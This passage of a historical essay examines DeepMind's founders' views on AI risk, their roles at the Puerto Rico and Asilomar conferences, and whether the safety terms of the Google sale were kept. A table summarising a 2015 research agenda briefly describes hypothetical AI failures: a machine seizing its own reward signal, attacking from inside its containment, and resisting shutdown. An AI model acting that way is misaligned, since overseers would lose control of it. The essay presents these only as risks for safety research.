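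Computing power was a sensible reason to choose Google, but it had nothing to do with safety. Musk had apparently taken the warning seriously enough to argue that Google would be a dangerous owner, but Hassabis chose Google largely because, by his own account, it would get him to AGI sooner. Someone who thought AGI might end humanity could still defend the choice by arguing that others were going to build it anyway, so a careful group needed enough computers to stay ahead of them. The founders also insisted on safety conditions in the sale, and it is far from obvious that Musk would have been a safer owner than Page.

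### Was it a warning or a pitch?

The case that Hassabis was pitching Musk rests on how he approached investors. He told Metz and colleagues that he had planned to use chess as his "unique hook in" with Thiel. Mallaby says Hassabis opened by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and made his pitch only the next day, at Thiel's house. Musk cared about human extinction as Thiel cared about chess, so a story about extinction was the natural way to get his attention. Hassabis's colleagues at Elixir had also called him "the Jedi" for his powers of persuasion.

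DeepMind also needed money at the time, and according to Huxiu's essay, Thiel grew hesitant once AI became fashionable in 2012. The essay also claims that Musk invested partly because he believed a story in which DeepMind was the Manhattan Project and Hassabis was its Oppenheimer, a comparison that makes the company sound both dangerous and important. The essay is a reader's summary of other people's work, so it is weak evidence. But Mallaby heard the comparison from Hassabis himself, who was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood near the London crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

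In Isaacson's version, Hassabis hears a list of threats and adds one, which sounds like a warning. In Mallaby's version, Musk says he has the most important project in science and Hassabis answers with one that could defeat it, which sounds more like two ambitious men comparing projects.

There is also decent evidence that Hassabis's concern was sincere. Most investors would be put off by hearing that a product might wipe out humanity, so a founder has little reason to invent the idea for them. Legg had also been lecturing on the danger since 2009, so Hassabis didn't invent it for Musk. When the founders sold the company, they insisted on independent oversight of their AGI technology and a ban on military use. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused those terms. People who had used the danger only to raise funds could have dropped the subject at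 that point. But the founders' preference for Google had other causes too. Mallaby says that Hassabis lost enthusiasm for Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because Zuckerberg sounded as excited about 3D printing as about AI.

Documents from 2012 would be better evidence than any later interview of whether Hassabis believed his warning to Musk or tailored it to him as an investor. If DeepMind's presentations to ordinary investors left out extinction while its messages to Musk dwelt on it, Hassabis was tailoring the warning. If he gave the same warning to colleagues and scientists who had no money to offer, he probably believed it. It would also help to know whether he asked Musk to invest before they discussed AI.

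From what is known, Hassabis's warning was probably sincere, and he probably also knew it would help him. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build AGI. For someone who believes that, warning a billionaire about the danger is nearly the same as asking him to back DeepMind. Hassabis lost nothing by giving the warning, and Musk's money let DeepMind do more of the work Hassabis had just called dangerous.

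### How much of Musk's concern came from Hassabis?

Musk began warning publicly about AI roughly two years after the lunch. In a 2014 interview on CNBC, he brought up the Terminator films and said there were "some scary outcomes". Fortune (2017) linked the interview to his reasons for investing in DeepMind. He made his remark about summoning a demon also in 2014. He also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, in a post reproduced by The New York Times (2018), and added that people needed to be "super careful with AI".

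By then Musk had other reasons to worry. He had seen DeepMind's progress from the inside, read Bostrom, and argued with Page. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers almost obsessively during his late-night conversations with Page, who was dismissive. Page eventually called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species.

Musk himself attributes his concerns about AI mainly to Page. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his concerns had crystallised in a 2015 meeting with Page and that the insult was the reason OpenAI exists. The meeting can't fully explain his concerns, because he had warned the public on CNBC a year earlier. Tracing OpenAI's founding mission to a quarrel with Google also suited his case, since he was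 suing OpenAI for abandoning that mission.

The date of the quarrel is uncertain too. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it at his 44th birthday party in July 2015. The later date has better support. But if Musk was already telling Hassabis at the end of 2013 that Page shouldn't control AI, Musk and Page must have disagreed well before the 2015 party.

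Hassabis can fairly take credit for prompting Musk's early concern about AI. Their lunch came before every other influence in these accounts, and it led directly to the investment that let Musk watch the field. The lunch explains much less about how fierce his concern became or whom he blamed. Musk moved in Thiel's circle, where people had been discussing dangerous AI for years, and he would probably have come across the argument by 2014 even without meeting Hassabis.

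## What part did DeepMind play at Puerto Rico and Asilomar?

DeepMind's three founders helped plan a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that brought leading AI researchers together with the risk community. Hassabis spoke there and at its sequel in Asilomar two years later. The two meetings produced an open letter, a research agenda and a list of 23 principles, and made it easier for mainstream scientists to talk about the dangers of advanced AI. None of these documents bound DeepMind. But at Asilomar Hassabis said in front of his competitors, more plainly than in any of his lectures and interviews from those years, that a race between developers could lead them to cut back on safety.

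### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held the first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others had set up the institute in 2014, and Tallinn funded the conference. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, including Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, as well as Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google.

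As well as attending, the founders lent the event their names and presumably had some say over its topics and speakers. Their involvement mattered to the organisers. Philosophers worried about AI had met before 2015, but a meeting that the heads of a leading AI lab had helped to arrange was much harder for other computer scientists to dismiss.

Hassabis spoke on the Sunday morning, in a session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" The organisers told speakers to leave ethics, and the question of whether machines would have goals, for a session at four that afternoon on the "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement by machines. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at that session, and Legg joined the panel alongside Yudkowsky.

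Hassabis discussed how to build AGI, and Legg discussed what might happen afterwards. Hassabis would similarly speak on creativity at the later Cambridge conference and leave governance to others. He may have preferred this division of topics, and as a committee member he could probably have changed it. But the organisers also needed someone to explain how human-level AI might come about, and few people were better placed to do so.

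What either man said is unknown. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission. This was stricter than the usual Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. The programme links to slides from the other two speakers in Hassabis's session but not from him. Secrecy probably made the discussion franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Hassabis was more open about the danger among colleagues than in public.

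### The open letter and its research priorities

By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter calling for more research on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). *AI Magazine* later printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the earliest names in the order they signed. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, are sixth, seventh and eighth. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* lists four of their colleagues, Laurent Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul, among the prominent signatories. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

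The signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits, that researchers should learn how to avoid "potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab, could both sign the letter. Two months earlier, LeCun had been at a dinner where Facebook's side tried to talk Musk out of his fears, as Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

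The attached research agenda went much further. Its main drafters were Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had co-written the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. They thanked Hassabis and 16 other named people for "valuable feedback". They divided the technical work into four problems, each of which gets harder as machines become more capable:

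| Problem | Question | Example from 2015 | The same problem in a very capable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Proving that the core of an operating system can't crash | Proving that a machine stays safe after it has rewritten itself |
| Validity | Was it the right specification? | A robot vacuum that dumps its dirt so it can collect it again | A machine that takes control of its own reward signal |
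| Security | Can anyone manipulate the system? | Hacking through software bugs | Containing a machine that might attack from the inside |
| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Handing a self-driving car back to its driver | A machine with a reason to resist being switched off |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies $\psi$". The proof can be correct and still give no protection, because $\phi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ poorly describes what people wanted. The vacuum cleaner fails in the second way. Its designers wanted a clean floor but asked for as much collected dirt as possible, and no proof could have shown them the mistake because they had never formally stated what they wanted.

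The entry on reward signals is directly relevant to DeepMind's work. The company's Atari program could raise its score only by playing well, but a much more capable program might find a way to change the score directly or manipulate whoever sets it. Russell and colleagues expected something like this to happen in reinforcement learning once systems became very capable and general. When Hassabis presented reinforcement learning at Oxford a year later as a route to human-level intelligence, he had already given feedback on the agenda that listed this serious flaw, though the acknowledgement doesn't describe his feedback.

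The agenda also gave a reason to start work early that didn't depend on predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire, because the chance is high enough to justify the premium. The drafters argued that, similarly, a more than negligible chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was enough to justify a modest amount of research. They added that experts had a poor record of ruling things out. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) point out in the final version that Szilard thought of the chain reaction less than a day later. Someone who believes, as Hassabis said he did, that AGI is decades away can accept this argument. But it supports only a modest investment and does little to settle whether a company should slow down.

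### Musk's 10 million dollars

On 15 January Musk gave the Institute $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants, most of it for technical work on AI (CSER (2015) announced the gift the same day). He gave the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). The signatures, which DeepMind's founders had helped to supply, let him present the gift as support for a scientific consensus, though he had been alarmed for years and hardly needed persuading.

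The first round offered about $6 million and drew nearly 300 applications. After reading the proposals, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The 37 winning projects included three on teaching machines what people prefer by observing their behaviour, one at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and one on human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy considered this the first set of grants aimed at getting mainstream academics to work on AI safety.

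None of the projects it describes was DeepMind's. Open Philanthropy also found deep learning, which DeepMind was using to build its systems, "somewhat under-represented" in the programme, perhaps because several strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew when they saw how much paperwork the modest budgets required. Universities therefore got money to study safety in many kinds of system, but rather little of it was for deep learning. Anyone who wanted that research done soon still depended largely on the companies.

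Puerto Rico probably had its greatest effect on what scientists felt able to discuss. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), Dewey said he was excited that the AI community was accepting his institute's kind of research. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, also at Oxford, told Metz that people could talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". In 2009 Legg's fellow researchers had kept the term AGI out of their papers for fear of ridicule. The three founders helped to end that fear, and they gave up little by doing so, because by 2015 DeepMind benefited when people took AGI seriously.

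### Asilomar, January 2017

The second conference was held at Asilomar, a symbolic location because geneticists had met there in 1975 to discuss whether their experiments might do harm. DeepMind had nobody on the organising committee this time, but its staff appeared throughout the programme that Conn published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). Suleyman sat on a panel about automation and work. Viktoriya Krakovna gave one of the opening talks, and she and Legg joined a panel on technical research. At a workshop for the grant winners just before the conference, Jan Leike sat on a "red-team" panel about what could go wrong with AGI.

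Two years earlier Krakovna had been a doctoral student at Harvard, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and one of the local organisers in Puerto Rico. She now did safety research at DeepMind, as did Leike, who divided his time between the company and Bostrom's institute. Hiring people to study the danger costs more than signing a letter, so the two researchers on the programme are better evidence of serious interest than the seven names on the open letter.

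Hassabis gave a talk on Saturday 7 January, in a session on whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. LeCun and the futurist Ray Kurzweil also spoke. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with six others, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The organisers had kept consequences out of the equivalent session at Puerto Rico, but at Asilomar they asked the speakers how to make future systems more robust, so that they would do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked.

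That afternoon Legg spoke in the session on superintelligence. The organisers published only what speakers had approved, under a confidentiality agreement they called a "FrieNDA". Conn links to slides and videos of Bostrom's and Tallinn's talks in the same session, but to neither for Legg's. His talk might have shown how his view had changed since the Halloween Scenario.

### What Hassabis said about a race

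After the talks, Hassabis joined a nine-person panel that included Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Tallinn. Tegmark, the moderator, began with quick questions and moved on to timescales, how to slow things down, risks and benefits (Pepping 2017, *AI Superintelligence*). He asked each panellist whether superintelligence was possible. According to Metz, they all said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no, and the audience laughed, knowing he meant the opposite.

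The Institute published a video of the panel, and the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* transcribes parts of it. The transcript is rough (the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson appears as "Eric Rinolson"), and its author was eager to find support for international oversight, but two of Hassabis's answers are clear.

In the first, he said that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols, or perhaps on verifying their systems even if "it's going to take 3 years". When asked in the second for a core challenge to tackle now, he named coordination. He wanted to avoid "this sort of harmful race to the finish, where corner cutting starts happening". He explained that safety work would suffer because it doesn't make a system more capable and may even hold it back. He expected coordination to be hard once national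 governments were involved, and he believed people had given too little thought to how many AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

Hassabis already had this worry by January 2017, and it runs through his speeches of 2025 and 2026. His remarks support McDowell's recollection that he was "very worried" about a race early on, at least for the later part of the period she described. They also go well beyond what he said about ethics at Oxford the year before. He apparently said more when the audience already accepted that AGI was possible.

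An example illustrates his point about three years. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for three years to verify its system and the rival doesn't, the rival finishes two years before it. If both stop for three years, the leader still finishes a year ahead, and both systems are safer. Each lab can therefore take the time to be careful only if it trusts the other to do the same. On the same panel, Bostrom proposed instead making sure that whoever gets there first has enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. His version needs no agreement, but it needs something close to a singleton. Mallaby attributes that hope to Hassabis, yet at Asilomar Hassabis talked about an agreement among several developers.

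Such an agreement would have delayed DeepMind's most valuable product by years. But Hassabis said what the leading developers ought to do together, not that DeepMind would do it alone or what it would do if the others refused.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hassabis refused to sign. His reasons appear in a book passage, almost certainly from Mallaby's biography, that the user williamkiely posted on LessWrong. He argued that a pause would be useless unless the whole world, including China, joined, and asked, "Who would have monitored it?" He also thought a long pause could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving, and by the end someone with a home computer might have the computing power of a data centre.

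The first two objections also apply to the agreement he had favoured in 2017, which needed every serious developer to join and someone to check. Better chips would be a problem for a three-year delay too, though a smaller one than for the ten-year moratorium he used as his example. He could fairly reply that the two proposals differ in purpose. In 2017 he imagined developers testing a particular dangerous system, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped work on systems that nobody yet had a good way to test. There were also far fewer serious developers in 2017, so an agreement would have been easier to reach then, but nothing in the Asilomar documents suggests that anyone tried to turn his idea into one.

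It is unclear how soon Hassabis thought an agreement would be needed. The Trustless Computing Association claims that all the panellists thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. That doesn't fit what Hassabis said before or afterwards. In June 2018 he told Metz that people should use the quiet time to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come". He also called both Musk's views on AI and Zuckerberg's nearly opposite ones extreme.

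### The 23 principles

The organisers wanted Asilomar to end with a statement of what AI researchers agreed on. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they produced it. They collected opinions from earlier reports on AI and condensed them into a list of principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added new ones and sometimes produced competing versions. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

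Under that rule, a little over a tenth of the participants could block any principle by withholding support. The participants included staff from DeepMind, Google, Facebook and OpenAI, academics who considered superintelligence a distraction, and Yudkowsky. A principle that would have placed a heavy burden on one of these groups was unlikely to be adopted. The threshold made the list credible as a consensus but also kept it mild.

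The full list is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Five of the principles bear most closely on DeepMind's plans:

- Race avoidance (5): "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
- Capability caution (19): since experts disagree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
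- Risks (21): catastrophic and existential risks in particular need "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".
- Recursive self-improvement (22): systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures".
- Common good (23): superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization".

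Hassabis signed the principles. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January, according to CSER (2017). Signing didn't necessarily imply concern about AGI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told the Institute that the principle of capability caution bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI.

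The common good principle was the most awkward one for DeepMind. Alphabet owned DeepMind, so any superintelligence DeepMind built would by default have belonged to one organisation. Read literally, the principle implied that DeepMind's AGI should not be under Google's sole control, and people at the conference were privately discussing whether DeepMind could leave Google. But the principle can also be read more loosely, as allowing one company to own a superintelligence if it intends everyone to benefit, and nearly any company could sign up to that version.

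### What the documents bound anyone to do

None of them bound DeepMind to anything. The open letter recommended research. Most of the principles use "should", and those that use "must", such as the ones on existential risk and self-improvement, don't name anyone to carry out the measures or check them. Neither the letter nor the principles set reporting requirements, deadlines or penalties. The geneticists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had gone much further. They halted some of their own experiments before they met, which nobody did for the 2017 meeting, and the US National Institutes of Health soon turned their conclusions into rules for the laboratories it funded.

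The principles are also vague. "Commensurate" mitigation could mean a few researchers or a ten-year delay, depending on how likely one thinks disaster is, and the signatories disagreed about that. The public had no part in writing the principles. Experts and a few celebrities decided at a private meeting what would count as the benefit of all humanity, and anyone else could later sign the text but not change it.

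The organisers replied that the list was only a beginning. They published articles on individual principles, and the Future of Life Institute invited readers to disagree but asked them to "just do so politely". One of these articles, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), quotes the AI professor Toby Walsh calling the principles "a work in progress". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* that the participants were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity", which makes agreement on anything precise unlikely at a first attempt. This is a good defence of the conference but a weaker defence of relying on the principles afterwards, because the work would have had to continue, and the list still has the same 23 entries.

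Another weakness of the principle on racing is that a team can sign it sincerely and still speed up. A team that considers itself the safest builder of AGI, as DeepMind's founders did, can hurry for unselfish reasons, because it thinks the world is better off if it wins. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told Conn that cutting corners on safety is selfish, because a team risks harm to everyone for its own gain. That describes a careless company well, but not a team that hurries because it thinks this is best for the world.

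In July 2015 Hassabis signed another letter from the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Only governments could impose such a ban. DeepMind's founders had already insisted on a ban on military use when they sold the company, so signing required nothing new of them. The Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) explains that it verified some signatures by contacting people or finding a public declaration, but this established only that they had signed. Google's staff were more effective. In 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against a $9 million AI contract with the Pentagon, and Metz reports that executives then promised not to renew it.

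The other was the Partnership on AI, which DeepMind and Google founded in September 2016 with Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft to share good practice and discuss the technology's effects. Suleyman was one of its first two chairs. Unlike a letter, it was a permanent organisation where rivals met, which made it the nearest thing to the cooperation described in the race principle. But it couldn't inspect a member's work or stop a project, and members could leave. Conn noted in 2017 that its members were mostly Western, while companies in China were trying to catch up.

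By 2026 the pressure that Hassabis had described at Asilomar was much stronger. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival lab, refused some military uses of its models on safety grounds, that the US Defense Department then cut its use of them, and that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

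## What safety terms came with the sale to Google, and were they kept?

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for two safety terms: an ethics board to oversee any AGI they built, and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Neither Google nor DeepMind has named the ethics board's members, and a safety board that included outsiders met only once, in August 2015. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the AI model that Google DeepMind builds, for any lawful purpose on classified networks. The founders won more than start-ups usually do, but neither term is known to have stopped anything.

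### Why the founders wanted terms

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he changed his mind when large companies began paying enormous sums for AI researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, auctioned his services and those of two graduate students from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis then decided he had no choice but to sell DeepMind.

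Hodson doubts that Hassabis had to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. If Hodson is right, the founders could have refused Google's offer, which would help to explain how a company of about 50 people got Google to accept any conditions. By selling, Hassabis gave up the independence he had regarded as a safeguard, and the terms were meant to replace it.

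Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Google confirmed the purchase but not the ethics board, which the public learned of through a leak to the news site The Information. The news report *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million* described the board as a condition of the sale. Jason Inofuentes of Ars Technica, quoted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, understood that the board would decide how Google could use the research. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what DeepMind was so worried about, and couldn't tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

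The main source for the ban on military use is Metz and colleagues, who report it as one of the founders' two conditions. They don't mention surveillance, and the clearest promise about it came from Google itself in 2018.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson, who gives the most detailed account of the oversight term, reports that both sides signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of an Ethics Board. Google would own the company but couldn't take over that technology unilaterally.

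Hodson's only source for the contract is an anonymous person familiar with the sale. A second anonymous source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions and said only that it had cared about ethical oversight from the start. Hassabis has confirmed on the record that an ethics board existed. The contract is plausible but thinly sourced, and nobody has published its wording.

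The wording matters because a company may be unable to enforce a contract against its sole owner. Once Google held all the shares, it could normally have replaced DeepMind's directors, and the directors would have decided whether DeepMind sued Google. Good barristers would have anticipated this problem. They could, for example, have made the founders parties in their own right, so that Google couldn't end a case by replacing the directors. Hodson's source insisted that the legal protection was solid, but outsiders can't check this.

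The agreement also would take effect only once AGI existed, so it didn't cover AlphaGo or anything else DeepMind made by 2017. Someone would eventually have to declare that a particular system was AGI, and Google would have had a strong financial reason to say it wasn't. A high standard for AGI makes this problem worse. If AGI must be able to rediscover Einstein's physics, as in the test Hassabis proposed in 2026, a company could sell very powerful systems for years before the board had any say over them.

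If the founders did sit on the board, the board mainly protected DeepMind from Google, which had some value for anyone who trusted Hassabis more than Page. But the risk community also worried that careful, well-meaning builders could make a mistake, and a board that includes those builders is poorly placed to stop them. It is not known whether outsiders could have outvoted the founders.

### An ethics board without names

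In December 2014, almost a year after the sale, Hassabis was still setting up the board, according to the magazine profile that 9to5Google reprinted. The Guardian tried repeatedly to find out who was on it. Its January 2017 article, which a blog reprinted as *Deep Mind* (2018), reports that the newspaper had received only one on-the-record answer in three years.

Hassabis spoke about the ethics board in January 2016, at the press conference where DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and said its purpose at that stage was to educate its members. He said nothing major enough to announce had happened yet, but DeepMind might say more in future.

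Confidential business is a fair reason to keep minutes private but a much weaker reason to hide the members' names, because outsiders can't judge whether the members understand the technology or have a stake in the company without knowing who they are. DeepMind was more open about its health division, which it set up in February 2016. Suleyman gave that division an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, told Hodson that it provided "more radical governance" because members could speak freely.

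Even so, one panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Several people familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. If both accounts are right, he pushed for strong oversight of Google while resisting it for his own division.

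### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's founders had insisted on a safety board. Isaacson, who calls it a "safety council", writes that Page agreed to create it with Musk as a member. The board met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, nearly 19 months after the sale. Neither Isaacson nor Metz and colleagues say who sent the invitations.

Musk hosted the meeting. Page came with Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. These three executives were the people the board most needed to be able to overrule. Hassabis attended for DeepMind, and Suleyman gave a presentation. The outsiders included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher. Ord was the only person on the published list who studied existential risk professionally.

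DeepMind's founders reported that they were pressing ahead with the technology but knew it carried serious risks. In a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman warned of a surge in disinformation and predicted that as AI replaced jobs, the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth with those who couldn't find work and pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

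Musk agreed with Suleyman. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page sided with Schmidt, arguing that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The only argument on record from the safety board's one meeting was about employment, although the founders had asked for oversight because of AGI. The board may have discussed AGI at greater length, and the people who later spoke to reporters may have remembered the quarrel best.

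Musk and Page had argued about AGI a month earlier, at Musk's birthday party. Page expected people to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since this would be the next stage of evolution. If Page meant it, he could accept the outcome Musk most feared, so the two men disagreed about what the board was supposed to prevent.

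No account of the meeting mentions a vote or a decision. Musk left convinced that the board was a sham. Isaacson writes that Musk responded by holding dinners on how to counter Google and by seeing President Obama in May 2015. That order is wrong if the board met in August, and the August date is more reliable because it comes with details from people who knew about the meeting. Musk was therefore already looking for ways to counter Google before the board met.

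*Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, December 2015) reported on OpenAI, the new lab both men were backing. Musk wanted it to counter Google, and it had hired Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, away from Google. The board's members would have needed to see confidential research and plans to oversee DeepMind's work properly, but Google could hardly show these to two people funding a direct competitor.

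Metz and colleagues report that the board never met again, though they don't give the reason. Musk and Hoffman couldn't stay because of their conflict of interest, but that doesn't explain why the board ended, since Ord had no such conflict and Google could have invited other outsiders. No account mentions an attempt to replace Musk and Hoffman.

### One board or two?

The sources don't agree on whether the safety board and the ethics board were the same body. Metz and colleagues treat them as one and call the SpaceX gathering the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Isaacson describes only a council that Page agreed to create. Hodson describes only the Ethics Board in the contract, doesn't mention SpaceX, and wrote in 2019 as if that board still existed.

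Hassabis's answer of January 2016 is hard to explain if there was only one board. He would have been saying that the board was "progressing very well" when it had met once, five months earlier, and had just lost two prominent members to a rival. "Internal" would also be an odd word for a board that included Musk, Hoffman and Ord. It is somewhat more likely that there were two boards, an internal ethics board under the contract and a separate safety board of Google executives and outsiders.

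Neither possibility is reassuring. If there was one board, the body with legal control over AGI stopped meeting in 2015. If there were two, no outsiders are known to have sat on the board with legal control, and the board that did include outsiders had no known powers. In 2021 The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a different body, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Most of the council's members were senior Google executives. The Verge's account of the Journal's report doesn't cover what happened to the ethics board.

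### What happened to the ban on military use

The ban covered only DeepMind's technology, so the rest of Google could still work for the military. Google did so in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After staff protests in 2018, Google gave up the contract and published principles for all its AI work. According to DatacenterDynamics, Google promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

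These principles went further than the 2014 ban because they applied to the whole company and were public. But Google had made the promise to no one in particular and could withdraw it without anyone's consent. It did so on 4 February 2025, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes. Hassabis and James Manyika of Google defended the new version in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025). "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, adding that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune noted that the post didn't mention the promises Google had dropped.

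Google then signed a deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 for the use of its AI in classified projects. More than 560 employees had signed a letter asking Google to refuse the deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage". In a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading labs.

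In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that, after review by experts in military and surveillance law, he sent Hassabis a set of limits for government contracts. Hassabis passed the limits to senior policy staff, but Turner says nobody evaluated them before Google signed. Turner resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over existing military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that, according to the BBC, other staff had left or were preparing to.

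A refusal would have had serious consequences. The Next Web reports that the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to remove restrictions from its own Pentagon contract. One can also reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But the founders had asked for a ban on military use, and a promise to obey the law does not amount to one.

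Nobody has announced when the ban ended, or whether Google and DeepMind formally cancelled it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, which made it harder to separate DeepMind's technology from Google's. The lab that Hassabis ran was in effect supplying the military, though a lawyer could perhaps argue that Gemini falls outside a promise made in 2014.

### Were the terms worth anything?

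| Term | Was it written down? | Could anyone enforce it? | Did it ever stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board with control of AGI | Yes, according to one anonymous source | Perhaps, but only once AGI existed | No known case |
| Safety board | Unknown, unless it was the ethics board | No known powers | No |
| Ban on military use | Reported as a condition of sale, but no text is public | Nobody is known to have tried | No known case, and it didn't prevent the 2026 deal |

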